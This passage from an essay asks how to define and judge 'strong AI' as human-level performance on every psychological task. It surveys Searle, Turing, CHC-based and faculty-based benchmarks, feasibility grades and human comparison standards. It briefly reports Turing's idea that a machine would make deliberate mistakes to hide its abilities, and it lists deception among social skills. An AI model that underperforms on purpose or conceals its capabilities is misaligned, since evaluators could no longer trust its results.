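# Strong AI as human-level performance on every psychological task: how to judge whether a machine has it, and whether it is feasible

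## What strong AI means here, and what it means to call it feasible

Strong AI here means a machine that matches or exceeds humans on every psychological task. A psychological task is something a person does by using mental capacities, described by what counts as doing it well. Examples are naming a face in a crowd, learning a card game from its rules, planning a week's meals and working out why a friend has gone quiet. The definition does not depend on what the machine is made of, how it works inside or whether it has experiences. The claim that a particular machine already meets this standard needs different evidence from the claim that some machine could meet it, now or later, though people often make the two together. Before weighing either claim, one has to settle what the words mean, because "strong AI" has at least two common meanings and "feasible" can cover at least three different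 claims.

### Searle's strong AI and the performance standard

The philosopher John Searle (1980) used "strong AI" differently in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He meant the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things, as opposed to "weak" AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He argued against strong AI with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room.

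Strong AI in Searle's sense is the thesis that the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. The performance standard concerns only what a machine can do. If a program gave a computer a real mind, but only that of a five-year-old, the thesis would be true, and the computer would still fall far short of the performance standard. A machine could also match people at every psychological task without understanding anything. It would meet the performance standard, and Searle could consistently go on rejecting the thesis.

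Searle's question also differs from the performance standard because it concerns only programs. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program* (1990), he said his question was whether a machine could think "just by virtue of implementing a computer program", which he distinguished from any question about the causal powers of physical machines. The performance standard has no such restriction, so a machine that met it because of some peculiarity of its hardware would still count.

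Both senses are in use. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University define strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* uses the term in a sense closer to Searle's, in which weak AI is the claim that machines can act intelligently and strong AI is the further claim that such action can be real intelligence. Other definitions add more conditions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2015 definition that requires a strong AI to be conscious. A claim that strong AI has arrived, or that it never will, means little unless the reader knows which sense the writer intends.

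Which sense to use depends on the question. Searle's sense is probably the relevant one for deciding what people would owe such a machine, because in many traditions moral and legal standing depend on inner states as well as actions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The performance sense is the relevant one for deciding what the machine could do, such as whose work it could take over or whether it could run a laboratory, and it has the practical advantage that an outsider can check it. The usual mistake is to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other, for instance by citing high test scores as proof of a mind, or the Chinese room as proof that the scores must stay low.

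### Where the performance standard came from

In a 1637 passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, Descartes accepted that machines might do certain things better than any of us, but he thought they would always fall short in others. His reason was that human reason is "a universal instrument which can serve for all contingencies", whereas a machine's parts need a special adaptation for each particular action. Because the definition of strong AI used here covers every psychological task, it requires the generality that Descartes thought no machine could have.

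In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the funding proposal that gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that learning and every other feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The conjecture covers all of intelligence, but it doesn't specify how good the simulation has to be or which humans it has to equal.

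In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races, Gubrud (1997) worried about war machines that could run themselves, and used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" for the capability they still lacked. He meant systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do nearly any job in industry or war "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". They need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. This is nearly a pure performance standard, except that the requirement for complexity and speed concerns the machinery rather than the work it does.

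Gubrud's phrase did not spread at the time. The AI researcher Shane Legg independently came up with "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. The provisional title had been "Real AI". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but Goertzel disliked that term, partly because it implied that existing systems were "weak" and partly because Searle had already given it another meaning. The book defines AGI without comparing it to humans, in terms of a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn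 to solve problems the system did not know about when it was built.

Current definitions differ on which tasks a machine must perform and which people it is compared with. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which excludes unpaid tasks and allows exceptions among paid ones. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar required a machine to "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers required only that a machine be at least as intelligent as an average person. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and propose comparing a system's score on each with the distribution of human scores. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who quote the first three of these definitions among many others, warn of an "illusion of consensus",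 in which a shared term leads people to believe that they share a goal. They include "strong AI" among the terms that cause this illusion.

Defining strong AI as matching or exceeding humans on every psychological task is one of the more demanding definitions in this range. It is broader than OpenAI's, since comforting a child and following a joke are psychological tasks whether or not anyone pays for them. It is less demanding than Suleyman and Bhaskar's in one respect, because matching humans is enough.

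### Tasks, processes and computations

A schoolchild can multiply 17 by 24 with pencil and paper, a trader with an abacus, and a pocket calculator with transistors and binary digits. These processes have very little in common, but each succeeds if it produces 408. A performance standard measures success at the task, whatever the process. Burnell and colleagues made the same choice in their list of faculties, which covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. They credit the vision scientist David Marr with a discussion of this distinction.

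Ordinary verbs blur the distinction between a task and a way of doing it. Russell and Norvig, in the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* of their AI textbook, called the question "Can machines think?" ill-defined and compared it with "Can machines fly?" and "Can machines swim?" Almost everyone agrees that aeroplanes fly. A submarine crosses a harbour faster than any swimmer, but few people would say it swims, presumably because the verb suggests arms and legs. Anyone who wants to compare performance should therefore describe tasks with verbs like "cross", which don't specify how the task is done.

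Some processes are computations. A computation is a rule-governed change of states in which only the pattern of the states matters, not the material. Addition is a computation because it can be done with beads, chalk marks or voltages, and the sum is the same as long as each step follows the rule. Boiling an egg is not a computation, because it requires hot water and not just the right pattern of states.

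In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing gave this idea an exact form. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each of them blank or bearing a symbol, and it scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of conditions. The condition and the scanned symbol together fix the next step, which may be to write or erase a symbol, to move one square to the left or right, or to change condition. Here is a complete machine for adding one to a binary number, starting at the right-hand digit:

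- If the square holds a 1, write 0, move one square left, and apply these rules again.
- If the square holds a 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

The machine follows rules that concern only marks and squares. Given 1011, binary for eleven, it turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, then stops at 1100, binary for twelve.

Turing then showed that one can write the rules of any such machine as a string of symbols, and that a single machine can read that string from its tape and do whatever the described machine would do. This universal machine can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough memory and time. A phone, for example, can be a calculator and then a chess opponent without being rewired, though it is universal only up to the limits of its memory. Turing also made an exception for speed, adding "considerations of speed apart" when he claimed that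 one computer could do the work of all the others.

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out whatever anyone can work out by following a fixed procedure. Part of the evidence for it is that in 1936 the logician Alonzo Church, using different mathematics, arrived at the same set of functions that Turing machines can compute. It remains a thesis rather than a theorem because "fixed procedure" is an informal notion and a proof would need a formal one. The thesis applies only to procedures and leaves open whether the brain's work consists of them.

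Computationalism is the view that mental functions are computations carried out by the brain. When a woman picks up the phone and immediately recognizes her sister's voice, a computationalist holds that her brain has turned a pattern of sound into a pattern that stands for her sister, through a series of rule-governed steps. The brain's chemistry matters only because it carries out those steps. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computationalism and Searle's strong AI are logically independent. Some artificial computation might be thought even if some human thought is not computation, and all human thought might be computation even if no artificial computer ever thinks. The performance standard is also independent of computationalism, since a machine might do every task by processes quite unlike the brain's, and the brain might be a computer whose programs nobody ever manages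 to match.

Multiple realizability is the idea that different materials can carry the same kind of mental state. The same idea is hardly disputed for programs. MIT course notes on Searle explain that any substance that can carry the program will do, and engineers have moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors without changing the arithmetic. For mental states, the idea needs an argument. Someone who believes that an octopus can feel pain as we do, despite its very different nervous system, already accepts a modest version of it, but extending it from neurons to silicon is a further step.

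### Three grades of feasibility

When someone calls strong AI feasible, the claim may be any of these:

1. Logic and physics allow it. No contradiction or law of nature stands in the way.
2. It is affordable. The computing power, energy, time and money it needs are within what people could realistically bring together.
3. A known method leads to it. Someone can say what to do, step by step, to get there.

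"Feasible in principle" means the first grade. "Feasible in practice" means that people could build the machine with resources and methods they could have. That requires the second grade and a workable method, which people may not have found yet. In the third grade, they already have the method.

McCarthy and colleagues touched on all three in 1955 without separating them. They conjectured about what is possible in principle. They also doubted the available resources, conceding that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the major obstacle was method, "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

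Some arguments bear on only one grade of feasibility. Rapaport, in *Will AI Succeed?*, treats AI as the study of how far cognition is computable. Since computability is a logical or mathematical notion, he argues, only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and no such argument is as widely accepted as the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. If the argument works, it removes a logical barrier. The word "eventually" suggests more than that, but we can't work out from computability theory how long the work would take or who could pay for it.

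Russell and Norvig point out that a computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only a limited number of different programs, so in principle one could find the best by listing them all and testing each. They admit that this may not be feasible when the memory is large. Even a thousand bits, about enough for a sentence of text, allow 2^1000 possible programs, or roughly 10^301, which is too many to test.

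In 2005, the claim that a machine can beat the best human Go players passed the first grade but failed the third. Go is a board game with two players, no dice and nothing hidden, so best play must exist as long as the rules prevent endless repetition. Nothing in physics prevents a machine from making the moves, and a known procedure would find them by working through every line of play. But a Go board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, which gives about 10^172 arrangements (not all of them legal). At a billion billion arrangements a second, going through them all would take some 10^154 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The only procedure sure to work would therefore have taken far too long, and nobody knew a practical one that could beat the best players. Nobody could tell whether the claim passed the second grade, because the computing resources a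 task needs depend on the method used.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the top-ranked Go players, in four games out of five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AI researchers widely believed that such a victory was still at least a few decades away. The decisive advance was that AlphaGo learned which moves and positions were promising, so it could ignore nearly all the rest. The logic of Go had not changed since 2005, and computers, though faster, were still nowhere near fast enough for exhaustive search.

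A verdict at the third grade therefore needs a date, unlike a verdict at the first. The two common errors are to conclude that strong AI is impossible because there is no known method for building it, and to conclude that it is on its way because no one has proved it impossible.

### The two judgments

To judge whether a machine has reached the standard, one has to decide which human activities count as psychological tasks, which people the machine has to match, and whether "every" allows exceptions. One then has to decide which tests measure the relevant abilities, under what conditions the machine and the humans should take them, and how to assess a machine that excels at some tasks and does poorly at others.

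If a machine has already reached strong AI, then strong AI is feasible at all three grades. If none has, the question is open, and we must first say which grade we mean. To judge feasibility in principle, we must decide whether human mental functions are computations, whether a universal machine could then carry them out, and whether people have any ability that no computation can supply. Someone who means Searle's strong AI must also decide whether computing a mental function amounts to having it. Feasibility in practice depends on how much computing the work would take and whether people could find the right program, either by writing it or by having a machine learn it.

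## Deciding which tasks count as psychological

Nobody can test a machine on every psychological task, partly because people keep inventing new ones. A judge therefore needs either a rule for which tasks count or a list short enough to test and broad enough to represent the rest. Several candidates exist. Turing let an interrogator ask about anything. Psychologists have derived a set of abilities from a century of test scores, and cognitive scientists have catalogued mental faculties. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, listed what a theory of the whole mind would have to explain. These candidates overlap a good deal, but each leaves out something that another includes.

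### Lists that are too short or too human

If the list contained only chess, arithmetic and general knowledge, a program that put a chess engine, a calculator and a searchable encyclopedia behind a single menu would pass, even though it couldn't help anyone plan a holiday. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1994), in *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, used the term "toy models" for systems that capture only an arbitrary fragment of what people can do. Adding tasks doesn't help much if they are all similar, since a thousand exam questions mostly test the ability to pass exams.

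The opposite mistake is to tie the tasks so closely to human bodies that no machine could do them. Robert French argued in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) that Turing's conversation test already has this fault. He claimed that if the interrogators are rigorous enough, only something that has a body essentially like ours and has lived a life like ours could pass. They might ask what happens to your hearing when you yawn. French compared this with a test of strength that uses a rock weighing 25 tonnes. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will pass, so the test is useless for finding strong people.

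Language models have since been trained on a great deal of what people write about their bodies, so French may have overestimated how hard such questions are for a machine. But he is still right that if a list includes something only a human body or childhood could supply, "no machine can have strong AI" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about machines from it.

### Asking about anything

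*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing thought the questions could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. In an oral examination Turing imagined, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer replies that it wouldn't scan. A machine that had only stored a sonnet would probably fail to answer such a question. The great advantage of this method is that it has no fixed list of tasks for a builder to prepare for.

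But the interrogator tests only what they think of and have time for. An evening's conversation can't show whether the machine will remember it next month, and a typed conversation can't test whether the machine recognizes voices. Turing kept the interrogator from seeing or hearing the players to separate physical capacities from intellectual ones, so the test doesn't penalize a machine that can neither see nor hear.

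The game also requires a machine to hide abilities that would give it away, which strong AI doesn't. Turing expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because answering too quickly and accurately would expose it. (In his sample exchange, the answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after about 30 seconds and is 100 too low, though he doesn't comment on the error.) A machine that only has to match or exceed people can answer as quickly and accurately as it is able to. Open-ended conversation is therefore a good way to test many tasks, but those tasks shouldn't be described as imitation, and many others never come up in conversation.

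### Abilities found in test scores

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built mainly by factor analysis, a method for finding what a set of tests have in common. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between test scores. Suppose a thousand adults take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation of shapes and mental paper folding. People who do well at vocabulary tend to do well at general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.7 (0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The two spatial tests also correlate at 0.7, but the correlation between either verbal test and either spatial test is only 0.3.

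The analyst then supposes that each score comes partly from a factor, an ability that no test measures directly, and partly from something peculiar to that test:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, two tests of the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.84 fit both the verbal pair and the spatial pair, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. If a single factor were behind all four tests, the verbal tests would also correlate with the spatial ones at 0.7, but they correlate at only 0.3. So the analyst needs two factors, one verbal and one spatial. To produce the 0.3 correlation between verbal and spatial tests, the factors must correlate at 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43.

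With more tests and factors, the analyst can repeat the procedure on the factors and find still broader ones. CHC has this layered form. It groups many narrow abilities, such as associative memory, into broad abilities and places general intelligence above them.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, derived ten domains from the broad abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
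- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing things in long-term memory
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each broad ability divides into narrower ones with sample tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes planning a trip under constraints and working out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy. This approach is attractive because nobody had to decide by reflection alone which abilities are distinct, and because clinics already have tests for many of them.

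However, factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't find an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly every adult knows that a cup is still there when a cloth covers it. If all thousand adults get full marks on a test of this, their scores won't correlate with anything and the analysis won't produce a factor for it, yet a machine might fail the test. Hendrycks and colleagues test some of these abilities with commonsense questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Factor analysis is also limited to the tests people have been given, and schools and clinics have tested arithmetic far more often than tact.

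Using these domains for a performance standard raises another difficulty, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying ability. They distrust workarounds, such as keeping a huge record of recent text in view to make up for an inability to store new memories. If only success at the task counts, a workaround is as good as a memory wherever it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this workaround fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. I think the answer is to put tasks of that length on the list, where the workaround would fail.

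### Faculties and functions

Burnell and colleagues drew their ten faculties from test scores and also from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models, which can reveal abilities that everyone shares. For example, some people with amnesia can still learn and keep a new skill, which is evidence that learning a skill and learning a fact are different abilities, even in people who are good at both.

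Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and holding back a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some things that most people can do. They also say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. A machine could in principle score well on tests of planning, attention and memory and still fail at a task that requires all three, such as getting three children to school.

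Newell approached the matter differently. He complained that psychologists proposed limits on short-term memory without showing that anyone with such a memory could function intelligently. In 1980, and again in 1990, he drew up criteria for a theory of the whole mind, and a later version known as the Newell Test has twelve. Nine concern what a mind achieves:

- flexible behaviour
- working in real time
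- behaviour that serves its needs
- use of vast knowledge
- coping with error and the unexpected
- combining different kinds of knowledge
- language
- self-awareness
- learning

The remaining three are that the mind develops, that it evolved and that a brain can implement it. Anyone judging a machine should drop these, because they concern the mind's origin and material rather than its performance.

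Newell also requires one system to do all of this together, under time pressure and in changing surroundings. The chess engine, calculator and encyclopedia behind their menu would fail this requirement. But the criteria are loose. Taatgen's *Poppering the Newell test* objects that they stress the areas a theory should cover when they should exclude false predictions. This objection matters less for choosing tasks, where coverage is the aim. A related problem is that "learning" doesn't specify what the machine must learn, or how well, so a thermostat that adjusts to a household's routine arguably qualifies.

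| | Turing's conversation | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Newell's twelve criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sight and hearing | Left out | Two domains | Part of perception | No separate criterion |
| Movement | Left out | Left out, except moving a pointer | Part of generation | No separate criterion |
| Touch and smell | Left out | Left out | Mentioned, without detail | No separate criterion |
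| Lasting learning | Only within the conversation | Long-term memory storage | Learning and memory | Learning |
| Speed | Only a clue to who is who | A domain | Measured alongside the faculties | Working in real time |
| Creativity | If the interrogator asks | Fluency of ideas, under memory retrieval | Parts of it, under other faculties | Combining knowledge |
| Social skill | As far as typing shows it | Spread over three domains | A composite faculty | Left out |
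| Knowing one's own mind | If the interrogator asks | Mainly not making up facts | Metacognition | Self-awareness |

None of the lists is complete. It seems best to decide what counts by the definition of a psychological task (something people do with their mental capacities, and can do well or badly) and to use the lists as reminders. Leaving out anything that appears on any of the lists needs an argument.

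### Movement and touch

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. This reasoning has some merit, since a physicist who becomes paralysed does not become worse at physics.

Harnad (1991), in *Other bodies, Other minds*, proposed the Total Turing Test because he thought typed conversation covered too little of what a body with a mind can do. To pass, a machine must have all our linguistic and robotic capacities. For example, it must be able to find milk as well as talk about it. Harnad was partly motivated by Searle's Chinese room, which he took to show that a mindless symbol manipulator could pass the typed test. A robot that can pick out the objects its words refer to has at least some connection between the words and the world. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, found the case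 for the broader test unconvincing. He pointed out that it is hard to reconcile with Harnad's own view that no behavioural test gives even probable grounds for attributing thought.

The performance standard doesn't require settling that quarrel about minds. Catching a ball takes tracking, prediction and timing. Finding a key at the bottom of a bag takes recognizing a shape by touch. People use mental capacities to do both, and anyone can see whether they succeed. In 2026 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that cognitive and physical intelligence can be separated at all. If she is right, excluding tasks that involve movement won't leave a set of purely mental ones. A machine that had never handled anything might also reason worse about spills and knots. How much practical knowledge a system can get from text and video alone is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from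 task to task.

Only the control of movement should therefore count. One test is whether two people with equally strong and supple bodies might still differ at the task. They might differ at threading a needle or parking a car, but they would differ much less at lifting a heavy rock. To be fair to the machine, testers can give it a decent robot body, or have the machine and the human operate the same remote-controlled arm. The paralysed physicist is not a counterexample, because she lacks a working arm and the testers supply one.

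This makes strong AI harder to reach. A system that only exchanges text can't qualify, however well it writes. Someone who finds that unreasonable can claim only that a machine matches people at every psychological task that needs no body, as long as they state that restriction. The standard should not go beyond robotic ability, though. Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* describes a ladder of tests that continues to machines that also match us in their internal workings, but internal workings are not part of performance.

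### Speed and creativity

Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as a domain that includes reaction time and reading speed. Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, but they recommend measuring it everywhere. Their example is a self-driving car, which must spot a hazard correctly and in time.

The simplest solution is to include timing requirements in the description of each task. Braking two seconds late for a child is a failure. Taking six hours to book a flight is poor performance if a person needs ten minutes, but an hour's delay hardly matters for a proof that took mathematicians a decade. Speed then earns no credit by itself, and a machine can't make up for bad judgment with quick reactions.

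Creativity is harder to define. Creative work is commonly defined as both new and good. Burnell and colleagues object that quality is often a matter of taste, especially when the work has no precedent, and that novelty and quality may just be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They would instead test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues include a common psychological task, listing as many uses for a pencil as possible, but a long list may not contain any good uses.

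Creative tasks are easier to assess than creativity as a trait. People use their minds to write a joke for a wedding, design an experiment or find a tune for a lullaby, and judges can compare a machine's results with people's without knowing who made which. Judges will sometimes disagree, as they do about human work, so there should be several of them, but the task should still count. The old objection that a machine can never do anything really new relies on a standard that people may not meet either. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work wasn't simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

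### Emotion, social skill and feeling

A judge should distinguish tasks that involve emotion from having emotions. Recognizing that a colleague is angry is a task, and so is speaking in a voice that expresses sympathy. Burnell and colleagues list the first under social perception and the second under speech. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson was talking about having emotions when he said in 1949 that no machine could feel "grief when its valves fuse", and Turing quoted him at length.

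Feeling grief is not a task in the sense used here, because there is no performance to match. When we say that a widow is grieving well, we usually mean that she sleeps, sees her friends and talks about her husband, which are things she does. Whether computing could produce the feeling is a question about Searle's strong AI.

Feeling doesn't need its own entry on the list of psychological tasks, because any difference it makes to performance should show up in tests of other tasks. Turing's list of things people say machines can't do includes enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought any attempt to make a machine enjoy them would be idiotic, but he took the inability seriously because it might contribute to others, such as difficulty forming friendships with people. If a machine needs feelings to be good company, one without them should do worse when tested on that task. If it does equally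 well, feelings weren't necessary for the task.

Social skill needs its own category. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it among others, placing empathy under commonsense knowledge, facial expressions under vision and other people's beliefs under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues keep it together and add cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Deception belongs there, odd as that may seem, because people do it with their minds. The ability to deceive is distinct from the inclination to do so, and Burnell and colleagues treat such inclinations separately.

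### Comforting a friend

A man's father died three weeks ago, and a friend visits him. The friend does this well, roughly, if the man feels less alone when the friend leaves and nothing the friend said has made things worse.

Turing's interrogator could play the grieving man and judge the replies. He would quickly notice stock phrases, especially if he changed the subject or snapped at the machine. But a typed conversation would not test tone of voice, a hand on the shoulder, or whether the friend rings again on the father's birthday.

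The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues cover many of the abilities the friend needs, such as guessing what the man believes and wants, reading his face, speaking naturally and remembering his father's name. But most of their sample tasks for these abilities are short and separate. A system could correctly answer every question about other people's beliefs and still offer advice about probate when the man wanted to sit quietly.

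Burnell and colleagues come closest to covering what comforting the man requires. They list social cognition as a separate faculty, and their finer list includes easily overlooked abilities, such as suppressing the urge to talk about one's own bereavement and remembering to do something on the right day. Motor control covers the hand on the shoulder. But they admit that good tests of social cognition are scarce. Newell's twelve criteria would require the friend to cope, without a long pause, when the man suddenly laughs. Yet none of them is specifically about other people, so a theory could do well on all twelve and explain little about how people comfort each other.

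A fair test of comforting a grieving man would set the whole task, over several weeks, and compare the machine with people who attempted the same thing. The hardest part is deciding how to treat the man's knowledge of who is comforting him. He may care most that someone who knew his father took the train to see him. Neither a machine built last year nor the kindest and most skilful stranger could offer that, because neither has a shared past with him. A test of skill shouldn't count that against either of them.

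## Setting the human standard and the meaning of "every"

A nurse with thirty years in a hospice is probably better at comforting a friend than most teenagers, so anyone who claims that a machine matches humans at this has to say which humans. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things open: which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort each side gets. "Every" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the machine has no weak abilities, or only that its abilities are good on average, in which case a machine with a few weak abilities could still qualify.

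### Which humans

The median adult is better at a task than half of all adults and worse than the other half. This standard is close to what many people mean by "human-level", and testers can measure it with an ordinary sample of adults. But the median adult can't read a chest X-ray, play the cello or speak Finnish, so a machine that can't do these things would still match the median adult at them. The standard becomes more demanding if the list of tasks includes learning. With a teacher and a year of practice, the median adult could learn the basics of the cello, and the machine would have to do the same.

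Hendrycks and colleagues chose an individual well-educated adult as their standard, rather than a superhuman aggregate of what all well-educated people know and can do. But they say that a score of 100% across their ten domains represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test. Many graduates would score lower because they can't, for example, keep a beat or rotate a shape in their heads.

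Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability, as well as the knowledge and skills that people usually develop only in adulthood and with schooling. The people would do the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions, and the machine's result on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

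A machine that scores below the sample's median on any faculty has, in their view, a significant weakness. If it scores above the median on all ten, it will probably do well in many real situations. At the 99th percentile on all ten, it matches almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. They would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. A thousand randomly chosen adults, for example, are unlikely to include a concert pianist.

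A stricter standard is the best person at each task. The machine would have to diagnose like the best diagnostician and negotiate like the best negotiator, so no human would do any task better. But it is hard to find the best person and to know how much of a record score was luck. Burnell and colleagues mention a milder version, in which the machine must equal the highest score in the sample on every faculty, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

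Comparing the machine with all experts together is even stricter, because a team can do things that none of its members can do alone, such as designing an airliner. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) combined the individual and team standards by requiring the machine to pass a Turing test against someone in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. The judges in this test try hard to identify the machine.

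The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and practised forecasters, requires the machine to outperform the professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The machine must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Price and availability affect whether anyone would use the machine, but they aren't part of its performance, so a machine that did everything at six times the cost of human labour could still be strong AI.

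| | People to match | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult with mastery of all ten domains | None, for a full score |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education, at the median or the 99th percentile | None among the ten faculties |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional in each occupation | Up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation |
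| Samotsvety | A top-5% person who can consult experts | Anything the judges don't think of trying |

Forecasts of strong AI depend heavily on such details. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The experts gave 2116 as the date by which the full automation of labour, which sounds much the same, would have even odds of happening.

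For strong AI as defined here, it seems best to compare the machine with people who have had the usual preparation for each task. That means ordinary adults for following a joke and ordinary radiologists for reading an X-ray. When someone says that machines can't match humans at surgery, "humans" presumably means surgeons. No one person could meet this standard across all tasks, but on each task it is well below the best person's performance.

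Evaluators should choose the human comparison group before seeing the scores. Otherwise they can pick whichever group favours the verdict they want. An enthusiast could compare the machine with laypeople at law, for example, and a sceptic could compare it with the greatest living novelist at fiction.

### Why the average is the wrong rule

Strong AI requires human-level performance on every psychological task, so a machine that falls short on even one doesn't have it, however well it does on the others. The relevant measure is therefore its lowest score, not its average.

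Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's language models out of 10 in each of their domains:

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
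| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |
| **Lowest score** | **0** | **0** |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but the lowest score, for storing memories, stayed at zero. The sample tasks for that ability include giving the name of someone met yesterday and an address mentioned earlier in the day. An assistant with GPT-5's profile could do calculus for a firm but would not remember the staff from one day to the next.

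Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe a system as arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". Yet Khoja, who also co-authored the Hendrycks paper, uses the total score in his own forecast, giving a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

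This is less inconsistent than it looks. Perfect scores in nine domains add up to 90, so a total above 95 requires more than half marks in the tenth. The closer the threshold is to 100%, the less room the average leaves for a serious weakness, and at 57% it leaves plenty.

The claim that AI has already arrived sometimes relies on an even looser rule. Aguilera Briones examined one version, which holds that current systems are general intelligences because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. "Well-educated adult" suggests the demanding standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, but "many" drops their requirement that the machine do well on all of it. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim succeeded only under definitions based on task performance and failed under the psychometric one. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, but the table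 of scores is enough to confirm that the claim fails under the psychometric definition.

Definitions that allow exceptions need care for the same reason. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, requires AGI to equal or beat the best human specialists at "virtually all cognitive tasks", and a reader of its blog complained that it hadn't defined "virtually". The Forecasting Research Institute sets its allowance at 10%, but applies it within each occupation. A machine that could never remember last month's conversations, whatever the occupation, might still count as AGI if less than a tenth of the tasks in every job required it to remember them.

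### Between the average and the lowest score

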